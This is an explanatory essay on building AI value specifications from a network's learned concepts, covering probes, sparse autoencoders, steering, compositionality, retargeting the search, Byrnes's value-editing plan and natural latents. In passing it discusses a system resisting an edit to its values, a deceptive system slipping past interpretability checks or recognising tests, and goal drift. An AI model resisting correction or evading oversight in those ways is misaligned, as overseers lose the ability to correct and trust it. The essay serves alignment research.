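# Can an AI's Learned Concepts Serve as Building Blocks for Specifying Values?

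## What does it mean to specify values in an AI's own concepts?

Value specification is the task of stating what an AI system should pursue or respect, in a form that can govern its training or its choices. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Most current systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on data. A network learns its concepts during training, and programmers do not write them in. It forms representations, which are patterns in its internal activity that carry information about something and that its later computation may use. Under some alignment proposals, an engineer would find the network's own representation of honesty or harm and write the system's goal in terms of it, instead of defining the concept from scratch.

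Take a goal that sounds simple: help the user, unless this deceives a third party.

The engineer could write a formula by hand. This works where a program can check the result, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. Nobody has such a test for deception. A rule against false sentences, for example, would forbid fiction and permit misleading silence.

She could collect human judgements instead. People compare pairs of replies, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they would choose. She then trains the system to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with this approach, which is that an expressive reward model can learn many different mappings that all fit a limited set of data. If every deceptive reply in the sample is a letter to a landlord, the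 ratings don't establish whether people objected to the deception or to letters to landlords. Ratings also record choices without the reasons for them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

A designer could instead build the goal from concepts the network already has. *Goals selected from learned knowledge* describes this approach, in which the network first learns representations by any method and the goals are then selected from among them. Human labels are still needed to show which pattern represents deception, for example, but they only have to identify an existing concept rather than teach it. Prasad and colleagues argue that a very simple readout on top of existing features therefore needs fewer examples and has fewer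 wrong solutions it could learn.

### Activations, directions and the tools for finding them

An activation, written h, is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the activation at the last word-piece of a text, taken from a layer a little under halfway up the network. This vector has several thousand entries.

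A concept direction is a direction in a model's activation space along which a concept is more or less present. The simplest way to find one is to subtract two averages: Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the mean activation over texts that have the concept and μ₀ is the mean over texts that lack it. If deceptive replies average (3, 1) and honest ones average (1, 1), the direction for deception is (2, 0). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) repeats the best-known example, which comes from word vectors: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

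The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h ≈ ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + ρ₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one concept and each ρ measures how strongly the input has it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, on which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version that covers all or nearly all of them. The weak version would do for value specification, provided that the concepts one needs are among the "some".

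A probe is a small model trained to detect a concept from the activations. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum, w·h. With w = (1, 0), a reply whose activation is (2.8, 1) scores 2.8, so a probe with a cut-off of 2 marks it as deceptive.

Probes need a concept that somebody has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for candidates without labels, by learning to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

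z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z lists how active each dictionary entry, or feature, is, and the function σ keeps most of those values at zero. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions. Training reduces the difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ while keeping z sparse. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of the language model GPT-2, with 64 active at a time. After training, someone has to examine what activates a feature and name it.

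Steering means changing a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or removing one. A common form is h′ = h + a‖h‖w, where h is the activation, w is the vector and a sets the strength. In the toy numbers above, adding (2, 0) to the honest average (1, 1) gives the deceptive average (3, 1). Steering leaves the weights unchanged, which *From Weights to Activations* (2026) includes in its definition.

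Superposition complicates this, because a layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. In the smallest example that Shi and colleagues work through, two on-off features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means only the first is on, −1 means only the second is on, and 0 means neither or both. If each is on independently one time in a hundred, both are on one time in ten thousand. A decoder with one nonlinear step then recovers about 99% of each feature's variation, while the best linear probe recovers at most half. A poor probe score therefore does not show that a concept is missing. Superposition also matters for the landlord example, because it loses little information when features rarely occur together, and an "unless" clause is about two concepts occurring together.

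### Reading a concept, writing it, and aiming at it

Researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering. This is likely to cause problems, because the direction that best separates two groups can differ from the difference between their means. Suppose deceptive and honest replies differ on average by (1, 1), and within each group the two coordinates vary independently, the second with nine times the variance of the first. The best linear probe then weights the coordinates (1, 1/9), because the second is noisier, even though the groups still differ along (1, 1). In general, the probe direction is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within each group and Δμ is the difference between the group means.

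Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for steering the model, using three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from the noise-adjusted probe to the plain mean difference. They compared these at an equal side effect on unrelated text, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference. They computed their probes from a closed formula, so probes trained step by step might behave differently.

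*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a more severe failure, though in small evaluations. None of seven ways of choosing a direction, including using the probe's own weights, consistently changed success on held-out questions. The model's outputs did change, but not as intended. One learned intervention increased its reward during training but did no better than a random vector of the same size on 12 new tasks.

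Part of the explanation may be that a direction estimated from finitely many contrasting examples can absorb other factors that co-occur in them, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes. Geometry may also matter. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) observes that the effects of linear steering are less clear when a concept does not lie along a straight direction. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that probing reads the model's probabilities over answers and steering reshapes them, and that neither acts on concepts. On this account, a direction represents deception only to the extent that the labels people supply correspond to those probabilities. If so, "the network's own concept of deception" depends partly on the labels.

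Shi and colleagues offer a scale of six claims about a feature that helps to keep these results apart:

1. The activation carries some information about the feature.
2. A stated kind of decoder can read its value accurately.
3. An analyst has recovered its actual direction.
4. Replacing the activation with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour.
5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
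6. The account predicts the effects of changes that nobody fitted it to.

A good probe gets as far as the second claim. Successful steering is evidence for the fifth, and can come without the third.

A concept can also serve as a goal, either when training rewards the system for a high readout or when a planner searches for actions that produce one. Prasad and colleagues used the training approach to address made-up facts in a model's answers. Their probes score whether the model has properly retracted or corrected a doubtful claim, and the score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They run the probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the representation stays fixed while the behaviour changes. They also multiply the probe's score by separate scores for legibility and for staying on topic, so a low score on any of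 the three lowers the whole reward.

### The example as a formula

The same device serves for the goal about third parties. Let x be a possible reply, and let three readouts each give a number from 0 to 1: u for how far the reply helps the user, d for how far it deceives, and t for whether the person on the receiving end is someone other than the user. Then

V(x) = u(x) × [1 − d(x) × t(x)]

A tenant asks an AI to write a message to his landlord. A false claim that he has paid the rent might get u = 0.9, d = 0.9 and t = 1, for a value of 0.09. An honest request for more time might get u = 0.7, d = 0.05 and t = 1, for a higher value of 0.665. But if the deception readout mistakenly gives the lie d = 0.2, the same formula gives the lie a value of 0.72 and ranks it above the honest request.

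| Part | What must hold |
|---|---|
| u (helps the user) | It tracks benefit to the user, and not the user's approval or a helpful tone. |
| d (deceives) | It is high for a misleading omission as well as for a false statement, and low for fiction or for talk about deception. |
| t (third party) | It follows whose beliefs the reply affects, and not merely who appears in the text. |
| Combining rule | Deception and a third party together cancel the value of helping, while either alone leaves it intact. This holds for combinations that were rare in training. |

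### Why the combining rule cannot be a sum

The last row asks for compositionality, a notion from the study of language. In the standard statement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives, structure and the meanings of the constituents determine the meaning of a complex expression. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality*, put it as an equation. For every way of combining parts there is some function r such that

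meaning(A combined with B) = r(meaning(A), meaning(B))

Here r need not be addition. Additive composition, where the whole is a weighted sum of its parts, is one special case. John Buridan proposed a version of it in the fourteenth century, claiming that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. Pagin and Westerståhl give the standard refutation: "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" have the same parts and so the same sum, but they differ in meaning.

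A weighted sum can't express the rule about third parties either. Suppose V were a weighted sum of u, d and t. Deception without a third party should leave V unchanged (the user may have asked for a bluffing opponent at poker), so d must have weight zero. A third party without deception should also leave V unchanged, so t must have weight zero. But then the two together would leave V unchanged as well, and the sum would not capture the exception. Multiplying d by t solves this, but even the product fails if the readouts only detect that an ingredient is present. A reply that helps the tenant deceive his landlord and a reply that warns him that his landlord is deceiving him both contain help, deception and a third party, but they differ in who is deceiving whom.

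Steven Byrnes runs into a similar limit with the additive model he uses as a simplification in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. In that model, the value of thinking about a moon poster on a wall is a weighted average of the values of "the moon", "poster on a wall" and so on. For someone who loves the moon, the thought of a villain blowing it up should still have negative value, and Byrnes has to use the order of events (the moon is first present, then absent) to get that result.

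Compositionality alone is a weak requirement. In *Compositionality*, Nefdt and Potts (2024) report a formal result that, under the usual definition, any semantics can be made compositional if its meanings are abstract enough. An engineer needs a rule that she can write down beforehand and that still gives the right answer for combinations nobody has tried.

### Four questions about stability

A representation is stable if it keeps its identity and meaning. This can mean four different things, and a readout can be stable in one sense but not another.

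One test is whether a second analysis of the same network finds the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues measure this as the probability that a closely matching feature appears when the SAE is retrained from a different random seed. The average was about 0.75 in their main GPT-2 experiment. When a feature does not reappear, the problem may lie entirely with the SAE, since the network has not changed.

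The readout has to mean the same thing in other contexts. For example, a deception probe built using English letters about rent has to work on Turkish contracts and computer code. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that directions can drift across layers and languages.

A probe may stop working after further training, because new weights give new activations for the same text. Suppose the direction for deception changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The network still represents deception as well as before, but the old probe, with weights (1, 0), now misses it completely. Fitting a new probe with fresh labels can often fix this.

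The hardest question concerns changes in the AI's world model, its internal account of how the world works, and in its ontology, the set of concepts that account uses. Suppose the system learns that the landlord's messages go to another AI, which answers them without telling him. The examples used to fix the readout t do not determine whether this second AI is a third party or whether the landlord is still on the receiving end. Byrnes expects the web of associations behind a concept such as "human flourishing" to split apart as an AI learns more, and admits that his plan offers no control over which piece the AI will then care about.

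### A modest claim and a strong one

How much this matters depends on what the representations are for. There is already evidence for the modest claim that they are useful for training and monitoring today's models. Prasad and colleagues cut made-up claims by 58% in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized open model. Of that, 10 points came from the model itself producing fewer such claims. The other 48 came from corrections that the probes triggered, mostly because inserting them as the model wrote affected what it wrote next. People stay in charge in this kind of use, because they can compare the probe with a slower and better judge, refit it after each round of training, and drop it if it stops working.

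The strong claim is that learned representations can define what a highly capable system optimises. Byrnes suggests finding whatever activations go with "human flourishing" in a future AI and editing the system to give them extremely high value. He has no strong reason to believe that this would or wouldn't work. He also acknowledges that an engineer who looks for the concept by showing the AI videos of people saying "human flourishing" might instead find the concept of a person saying those words in a video.

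Success with the modest claim is only limited evidence for the strong one, because optimisation changes which errors matter. Suppose the deception readout badly underrates one lie in a hundred. A monitor that checks replies as they come will miss about one lie in a hundred, which may be tolerable. A system that scores 300 different lies and sends the tenant the one rated least deceptive has about a 95% chance of sending a lie that the readout badly underrates, if the errors are independent.

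## Which alignment proposals depend on this idea?

The idea is older than the large language models researchers now test it on. In *My new paper: Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, written for a 2015 workshop, Kaj Sotala argues that an autonomous AI may have to act on concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define rigorously. He reviews evidence that the human brain forms concepts using a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. If so, engineers could build an AI that forms concepts in a similar way, and it might arrive at similar ones.

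One reader asked how anyone could specify something that no one can define. Sotala replied that a definition lists necessary and sufficient criteria, but that people can also specify a concept by building a system that learns it by itself. Another reader compared this to teaching someone about the moon by pointing at it. The later proposals all rely on some version of this distinction between defining a concept and specifying it.

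Sotala's proposal requires the AI's concepts to match ours, including in cases new to both people and the AI. He says they might not, because human thought depends on having a body and a social life and may retain leftovers from evolution. An AI with the same learning rules could therefore still group things differently. His abstract called these issues "complications", but he agreed to change the word after a reader objected that they are core problems. His argument is about acquiring single concepts, so the proposal would also need a rule for weighing well-being against rights.

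### What goes wrong when the concepts don't match

Perhaps an AI could skip the concepts and infer values directly from what people do. This is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches a path ζ and works out which rewards R would explain it:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

The observer normally computes P(ζ | R) by assuming that the person plans well and knows how the world works. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) shows what happens when the person doesn't know how the world works.

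Their example is Alice, who wants coffee. She strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, whatever the distance. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues simulated this in three grid mazes. Blocks of 3 × 3 squares represent buildings, and some blocks contain passable squares called notches. A pink goal represents the bakery and a yellow goal represents the fast-food place. A simulated walker who prefers pink but ignores the notches reaches pink in only one maze and goes to yellow in the other two. The standard observer confidently but wrongly infers that she prefers yellow.

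A second observer infers the rewards together with T̃, the walker's own picture of what moves are possible:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

This observer correctly infers that she prefers pink. Most of the evidence for this comes from the maze where she reaches pink, because in the other two her path looks much like that of someone who prefers yellow. So modelling a person's concepts helps only if some of her behaviour distinguishes a mistaken belief from a different preference.

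People make the same inference fairly well. Of 100 participants who watched the paths, 70% got Alice's preference right in the hard case, and 98% or 99% did in each of the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with the second observer's and at 0.757 with the standard observer's. Those correlations appear to come from only four scenarios, so they are weak evidence about which observer people resemble more.

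The paper also gives a bound on the damage. Let T be how the world actually responds to actions, R_max the largest reward for one step, and γ the weight on each next step's reward relative to the current one. Then the two observers' learned policies differ in value, on the true task, by at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × max‖T − T̃‖₁

where the last term is the largest total difference in predicted probabilities for any action. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, a difference of 0.02 limits the gap to 1.8. Alice's mistake about the door is as large as possible (a difference of 2), which gives 180. But no policy can earn more than 10 in total at these settings, so a limit of 180 rules nothing out. The formula therefore guarantees that small conceptual errors do limited harm. It doesn't show that large ones do great harm, and the evidence for that comes from the mazes.

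The main weakness is that Rane and colleagues told the second observer which feature a walker might overlook. A real city has countless such features, and they accept that their hand-coded model would not be enough there. They say their aim was to show that the problem exists. Their method also assumes that Alice's picture of the world stays the same across the mazes, and that the observer can combine any such picture with any set of rewards.

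### Just retarget the search

Inverse reinforcement learning infers values from behaviour, whereas John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes writing them into the AI directly. He noticed that people often defend complicated alignment schemes by saying that good interpretability tools would make them work better. He asked what one could do with great tools alone, and his answer was to "just retarget the search".

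He makes two assumptions. The first is that the AI ends up with an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction). For this he relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, on which different minds tend to learn the same concepts. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the AI, meaning a process that can take in many different goals and find plans for them. Given both, there are three steps:

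1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find its internal search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve the target.

Because the engineer sets the internal goal herself, this would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system trained towards one goal ends up pursuing another. She still has to choose the right goal, which is the outer alignment problem.

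Wentworth adds that the first step is probably more like writing the target "in the AI's internal concept-language" than searching through a set of concepts. This makes the proposal much more demanding, because the engineer has to know how the AI combines concepts as well as where to find them. For example, she needs to know how it distinguishes a tenant deceiving a landlord from a landlord deceiving a tenant. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" will be easier to express than "human values", and thinks finding out will take a lot of empirical work.

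He cautions that engineers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, even while it is only partly formed, because otherwise the AI might become misaligned before they retarget it. More seriously, he doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He would want a target that fails gracefully, and an AI that handles changes in its ontology well enough to preserve the target.

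Either assumption could also be false. Wentworth replies that without natural abstractions, many rival schemes would fail too, since interpretability might not work. He adds that an AI with no retargetable search might not be very dangerous, but this depends on the premise that dangerous intelligence requires such a search.

### Is there a search to retarget?

Most of the argument in the comments under Wentworth's post was about this assumption. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought it probably false of the systems that matter. He gives it a low prior probability because he considers it a very specific claim about how intelligence works. He also argues that search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it thought of. If an assistant drafts ten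 letters to a landlord and all ten are misleading, a better goal for choosing among them won't help much.

Wentworth answered that search can work without listing plans and checking each one. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses a heuristic (a rule of thumb) to decide which routes to explore first, and a program can generate such heuristics by ignoring some of the problem's constraints. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit. This rule works wherever the exit is, so changing the goal doesn't require a new heuristic.

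Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the whole AI is one search with one goal. He expected training to add shortcuts suited only to that goal, which would be of little use if the goal were changed. In the second, the search is a subroutine that the rest of the system calls with one subgoal after another. It's unclear how to retarget this design, because another part of the system chooses the subgoals.

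Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind. He would change only the "outermost call", the top-level goal, and let the search call itself on smaller problems such as looking up the landlord's address. Shah accepted that a trained system could work this way, and saw no very strong reason for the method to fail if it did. But he expected real systems to be more closely tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a smaller role.

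Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether an adult human's search could be retargeted. Shah doubted that anybody could do it, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it possible, although the result would pursue its target single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal person. As evidence of human flexibility, he described a colleague who, over a couple of years, had dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad by Christmas.

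Another commenter raised the chess program Stockfish, which combines a general search with very specialised heuristics for winning. If somebody told it to maximise the number of pawns it ever holds, neither those heuristics nor its table of solved endgames would help. By analogy, an AI that has the concept of human values might still be bad at predicting what promotes them, and could lose out to AIs whose skills fit their goals. A third participant replied that inefficient pursuit of human values could be good enough, provided that people retarget all the AIs that matter. The commenter who raised Stockfish thought the gap in efficiency would matter even under moderate competition. This objection would apply even if Wentworth were right about the architecture, because a system can know what to aim at and still be bad at achieving it.

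This is hard to settle while the central term, "search", is vague. *Searching for Search* (2022) observes that we don't really know what search is beyond the familiar examples, and have very little idea which algorithms neural networks learn. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a less ambitious use of the same tools, in which engineers who can read the search's goal but can't change it could restart training whenever the goal is wrong. Shah preferred schemes that, unlike retargeting, get some benefit from weak tools. In debate, for example, where AIs argue against each other, one AI could point out that its opponent is thinking about synthesising pathogens.

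### Giving a concept value

Steven Byrnes's plan doesn't depend on a search emerging in training, because he has in mind systems whose programmers build one in. These use model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns a world model, and it also learns a value function, which scores the thoughts and plans that it considers. His plan for editing the value function goes roughly as follows:

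1. Train the system until its world model contains the concept "human flourishing", which it would need in order to understand human language.
2. Find the activations that go with this concept, and check when they occur and what they connect to.
3. Give those activations an extremely high value, and perhaps set every other value to zero.
4. Let the system go on planning and learning.

The system has to understand flourishing before it becomes willing and able to resist the edit. If the edit sets the value of everything else to zero, the system might neglect to recharge its batteries, because it would have to reason explicitly from charging to flourishing every time. Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the learning algorithm attaches new value to whatever helps people flourish. But the algorithm makes no basic distinction between means and ends, so the system might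 one day pursue a means at the expense of flourishing. He hopes this is less likely because a means should get less value than the end it serves.

Byrnes argues that the system would not edit itself to believe that everybody is flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values, by which a false belief about flourishing is not worth having.

Byrnes's plan needs compositionality in a different place from Wentworth's. Byrnes thinks the target has to be a single unit in the world model. When a commenter proposed the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are, he answered that this was a complicated thought with several steps and that his method needed an atomic concept. In his plan, concepts are combined later, when the value function scores plans with many parts. An engineer who wanted the system to help the user unless doing so would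 deceive a third party would therefore need the system to have one concept for the whole rule, including the exception.

Byrnes has become less hopeful about the plan. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of the year, he writes that it has "severe issues" that might not be solvable. His main concern is whether the desire an engineer plants would stay stable as the AI keeps learning, discovers new options and has to extend its concepts to cases they never covered. An AI devoted to human flourishing might, for instance, try to stop people from changing into something that no longer fits its idea of a human. Byrnes is also uneasy that the AI's motives would be so unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

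As an alternative, he considers writing a reward function inspired by human social instincts and letting the AI's desires develop from that. He sees severe problems there too, and regards the two plans as points on a spectrum. In later writing he is much more pessimistic about editing desires directly than about the reward-function approach.

### Selecting goals from what a system already knows

Byrnes's plan is an example of a broader approach that Seth Herd calls *goals selected from learned knowledge*. Herd contrasts this approach with alignment by reinforcement learning, in which engineers reward behaviour that tends to accompany the values they want. Critics argue that this method is imprecise and that the resulting goals may generalise badly. Herd takes these criticisms seriously but thinks reinforcement learning might still work.

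Herd proposes that engineers select the goal mainly in the part of the system that evaluates plans, often called a critic, rather than in the part that selects actions. This matters because the same action can serve different goals in different contexts. Making a system more inclined to send polite letters, for example, doesn't determine what it is trying to achieve with them.

A reader objected that steering methods usually reach only about 70% accuracy on behaviour outside the conditions researchers developed them in. Herd agreed that the tools aren't yet good enough to do this safely, but replied that with an AI below human level, engineers could probably make several attempts in isolation and check each one. He acknowledged that a deceptive system could still get past them if their interpretability tools were poor. His answer is reasonable for weaker systems, but it helps little with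 one that can recognise that it is being tested.

Herd has since come to favour the simpler goal of following a person's instructions. A person who keeps overseeing the AI could correct its goal if it drifts or if the engineers chose it badly. This approach relies less on compositionality, since the person can state each exception when it comes up. The AI still needs to keep a stable idea of whose instructions count and what they mean.

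| Proposal | What the AI must have | What must stay stable | What must combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala: learn concepts as people do | Human-like concepts, despite having no human body or social life | The match with human concepts, including in unfamiliar cases | Fuzzy concepts such as well-being and rights, by a rule still to be found |
| Rane and colleagues: infer concepts and values together | A representation of how a person sees the situation, mistakes included | The person's view of the situation while the AI observes her | Any view of the situation with any set of rewards |
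| Wentworth: retarget the search | Concepts that can express the target, and a general search that accepts it | The target's meaning when the AI's ontology changes | The parts of the target, in a concept-language that engineers can write |
| Byrnes: give a concept high value | A single concept of flourishing, learned before the AI can resist the edit | The concept's link to real flourishing as the AI keeps learning | The values of a plan's parts into a sensible value for the plan |
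| Herd: select goals from learned knowledge | A representation of the goal that engineers can find and connect to the critic | The chosen goal's meaning, and its priority over other goals | The parts of the goal, unless one concept such as following instructions is enough |

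## Why would different minds learn the same concepts?

Most of these proposals assume that an AI will end up with concepts close to our own. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth relies on for retargeting the search, is one possible explanation of why that might happen. An abstraction is a summary of something complicated that leaves out most of the detail. According to the hypothesis, the world allows good summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same ones. For example, a pedestrian, a dog and a self-driving car all need to know where a lorry is and how fast it is moving, but not the positions of its pistons, which have almost no effect on anything across the street.

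In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that abstraction depends mostly on how the world is structured. The further claim that evolution or training selects minds whose internal organisation reflects this structure needs its own support.

### Shared ingredients or a shared concept of value

People often conflate two versions of the hypothesis. The first is that widely shared concepts, such as person, pain or promise, are enough to describe the things humans value. The second is that "human values" is itself one of those concepts, which many kinds of mind would learn as a unit. Wentworth endorses the first and is agnostic about the second. He guesses that niceness and cooperation are more likely than "human values" to be natural concepts, but he isn't confident, and he accepts that they may be natural only in a world made up mostly of human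 minds.

If only the first version is true, an engineer gets the basic concepts but still has to work out how to combine them into a specification of values, so her success depends on whether concepts combine predictably. If the second is true, a plan like Byrnes's could attach value to a single concept.

The second version also has a weaker form. Any AI that has to predict English text will learn English grammar, even though no alien would come up with it on its own. An AI that has to predict people may likewise need a representation of what they value. A commenter makes this argument under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), in which Wentworth explains where he differs from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk. The commenter points out that students' mistakes on a maths problem are easier to predict if you know the right answer, and argues that people are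 similarly easier to predict if you know what they are trying, and often failing, to say they want. He sees little reason for the AI to adopt those values just because it represents them. Another reader doubts that there is a right answer to represent, since even one person's values may not form a coherent whole outside familiar circumstances.

Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that a powerful AI's concepts will be alien in ways that matter. In the extreme case he describes, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the AI. Retargeting the search would then fail, and so would Herd's simpler goal of following instructions, because the AI couldn't faithfully represent what the instructions mean. In a milder case, the translation fits but is long, and engineers would have to install it very precisely.

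### A theorem about translation

Two models can make identical predictions and still differ completely internally, a difficulty that Wentworth and Lorell (2025) trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Natural Latents*, they prove conditions under which one mind's concept must also be available to another.

Their setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, who both predict the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains these with a latent variable, a quantity in the agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly. Call Alice's A and Bob's B. The theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions:

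P_Alice(X₁, X₂) = P_Bob(X₁, X₂)

It also assumes that each latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common, a condition called mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A), and likewise for B

Suppose a gas is at equilibrium in a closed container. If one chunk of it is hot, another chunk some distance away probably is too. But once you know the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one chunk gives you no more information about the other.

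The last condition is redundancy, which means that an observer can work out the latent from either part alone:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature passes this test, at least approximately, because measuring either chunk gives the same answer. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

The central step of the proof is that any mediator determines any redundant variable, because a redundant variable can be read off each of the two parts, and all the information they share goes through the mediator. Suppose Bob's latent B didn't determine whether the gas was at 20 or 30 degrees. By mediation, the two chunks vary independently once B is fixed, so sometimes one would be at 20 degrees and the other at 30, which never happens at equilibrium. So B must determine the temperature, even if Bob has never heard of temperature and B is a long list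 of other quantities. The natural latent conditions are therefore sufficient to guarantee that A is a function of whatever mediator Bob uses.

They are also necessary. Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use, and he could choose B = X₁. This is trivially a mediator, because someone who already knows everything about the first chunk can't learn more about it from the second. Alice's latent must be a function of B, so in this case it must be determined by X₁ alone. Bob could also choose B = X₂, so her latent must be determined by X₂ alone as well, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

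The conditions are necessary only for a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob, including very odd ones. A human concept that fails them may still translate well into a particular AI, but engineers would have to check.

### How large the errors are

Real variables meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem includes an error bound. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

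In the worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and she initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent once she knows it. The redundant variable is the median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, both batches will almost certainly have a majority of heads. The medians are likely to differ only when the bias is close to one half.

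On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. A rough calculation gives about the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias falls in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. Within that band the uncertainty is about one bit. The theorem then says

uncertainty about the median, given the bias ≤ ε_mediation + 2 × ε_redundancy = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

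and a more careful version of the proof brings this down to 0.058.

The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't account for everything the batches share. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't capture this. So the bias largely determines the median, but not vice versa. Similarly, an AI's richer variable could determine a human concept without the concept determining the variable. Translation works in both directions only when both latents are natural.

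### Where the assumptions are weak

People and AIs will agree about thermometers, but they are less likely to agree about everything else, since one reason for building a highly capable AI is that it can predict things people can't. The theorem only requires them to agree about X₁ and X₂, but its error bound doesn't cover disagreement about those. *Abstractions are not Natural* also argues that for any concept, one could probably build a system that observes the same world without forming that concept, just by giving it different sensors. For example, a machine that can't detect colour won't form the concept "blue", however intelligent it is.

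The agents also have to divide the world into the same parts. Suppose two thermometers in a room each show the temperature plus a small error of their own. Either reading is enough to estimate the temperature, so the information about it is redundant. An agent could instead describe the two readings by their average and their difference. This loses no information, but the temperature can't be estimated from the difference, so the redundancy is gone. Critics of Wentworth's earlier results raised this problem using the positions of two particles as an example. He replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing things up, because what happens in one place mostly affects what is nearby, and nobody has reason to use variables that mix distant places together. The critics were not persuaded, since physicists often describe particles by their centre of mass and the distances from it.

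How we divide the data into parts also affects how large the errors can be. Wentworth and Lorell note that treating 1,000 die rolls as 1,000 separate parts gives a poor guarantee, because the error bound grows with the number of parts, while treating them as two batches of 500 gives a much better one.

Finally, a natural latent has to exist. An exact one exists only if some constraint ties the two parts together with certainty and the parts are independent once the value of that constraint is known. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even an approximate natural latent doesn't always exist.

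### Do honesty and consent qualify?

The theorem doesn't cover particular human concepts, so we can only guess how it applies to them. The honesty of a single act looks like a doubtful case. Suppose the tenant writes that he has paid the rent and his bank statement shows that he hasn't. The deception depends on how the message, the bank statement and his beliefs relate. Neither the message nor the statement reveals it alone, so there is no redundancy between them. A person's general honesty is closer to temperature, because his letters to his landlord and his emails to his employer are both evidence of it. But plenty of people are scrupulous with friends and lie to landlords, so estimates of a person's honesty from two such sources will often differ.

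Consent does better in some respects. If a patient agreed to an operation, the signed form, her memory and the surgeon's notes all record that she said yes. But whether this counts as consent also depends on what she understood and whether she felt able to refuse, which may be recorded only in her memory. People also disagree about how much understanding is enough.

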